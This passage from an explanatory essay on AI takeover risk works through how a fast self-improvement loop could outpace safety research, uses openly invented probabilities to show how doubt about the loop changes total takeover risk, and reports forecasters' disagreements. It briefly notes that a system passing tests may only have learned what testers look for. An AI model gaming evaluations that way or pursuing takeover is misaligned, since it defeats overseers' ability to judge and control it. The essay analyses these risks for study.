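A fast loop could also produce dangerous systems before researchers know how to control them. Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away at today's pace, and safety researchers need four years to prepare for it. They would finish with a year to spare. But if capabilities progress ten times faster and safety research only three times faster, the capability would arrive in six months, when researchers would have done only a year and a half of the four years' work.

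Safety research might speed up more than that. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. In the example, safety research would have to become at least eight times faster to finish in time. If it kept up fully, becoming ten times faster, researchers would finish only about five weeks before the danger arrived. That may be too little time for a government to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

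Success is also harder to measure in safety research than in much of capability research, because a system that behaves well in tests may only have learned what its testers look for. Christiano told Patel that better grading of AI systems' work would help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better-than-even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the explosion, which means relying on their research before anyone knows whether they are trustworthy.

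### How much does the loop change the total risk?

The following example uses invented probabilities to show how doubts about the loop affect the overall risk. Suppose that the chance of takeover is 0.4 if the loop is fast and 0.1 if it isn't. If p is the probability of a fast loop, then:

total risk = 0.4 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

| Probability of a fast loop | Total risk | Share of the risk that comes from cases without a fast loop |
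|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% |

Someone who gives a fast loop a probability of 0.5 but reasons as if it were certain would put the risk of takeover at 0.40 instead of 0.25. It is also a mistake to treat doubt about a fast loop as a refutation of takeover risk. Lowering the probability of a fast loop from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the total risk by only about half, from 0.25 to 0.13. Most of the remaining risk comes from cases without a fast loop, where warning shots and gradual disempowerment matter more than a sudden lead.

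The size of the change depends on how likely takeover would be without a fast loop. If that chance were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same change of mind about the loop would lower the total from 0.21 to about 0.06. If it were 0.3, the total would fall only from 0.35 to 0.31.

Whether a takeover argument needs a fast feedback loop also depends on the period it covers. Without a fast loop, there may be little risk over the next year, because AI systems would not have time to become capable enough. Over 50 years, though, human researchers might build equally dangerous systems at an ordinary pace. Evidence against a fast loop is therefore a much better reply to Christiano's warning about the next year than to Carlsmith's argument about the period up to 2070.

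Forecasters disagree about both the likelihood of a fast loop and the risk with or without one. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier led the work on estimating r for software. Erdil gave a software intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years and called this his main disagreement with both Kokotajlo and Christiano. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. With the invented probabilities above, Erdil's range would imply a total risk of 13–16%, and Kokotajlo's figure at least 25%. They also disagreed about how well AI systems that far outnumbered and outthought people would treat people, which affects the risk whether the loop is fast or slow.

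Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concludes that an adequate plan must work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.
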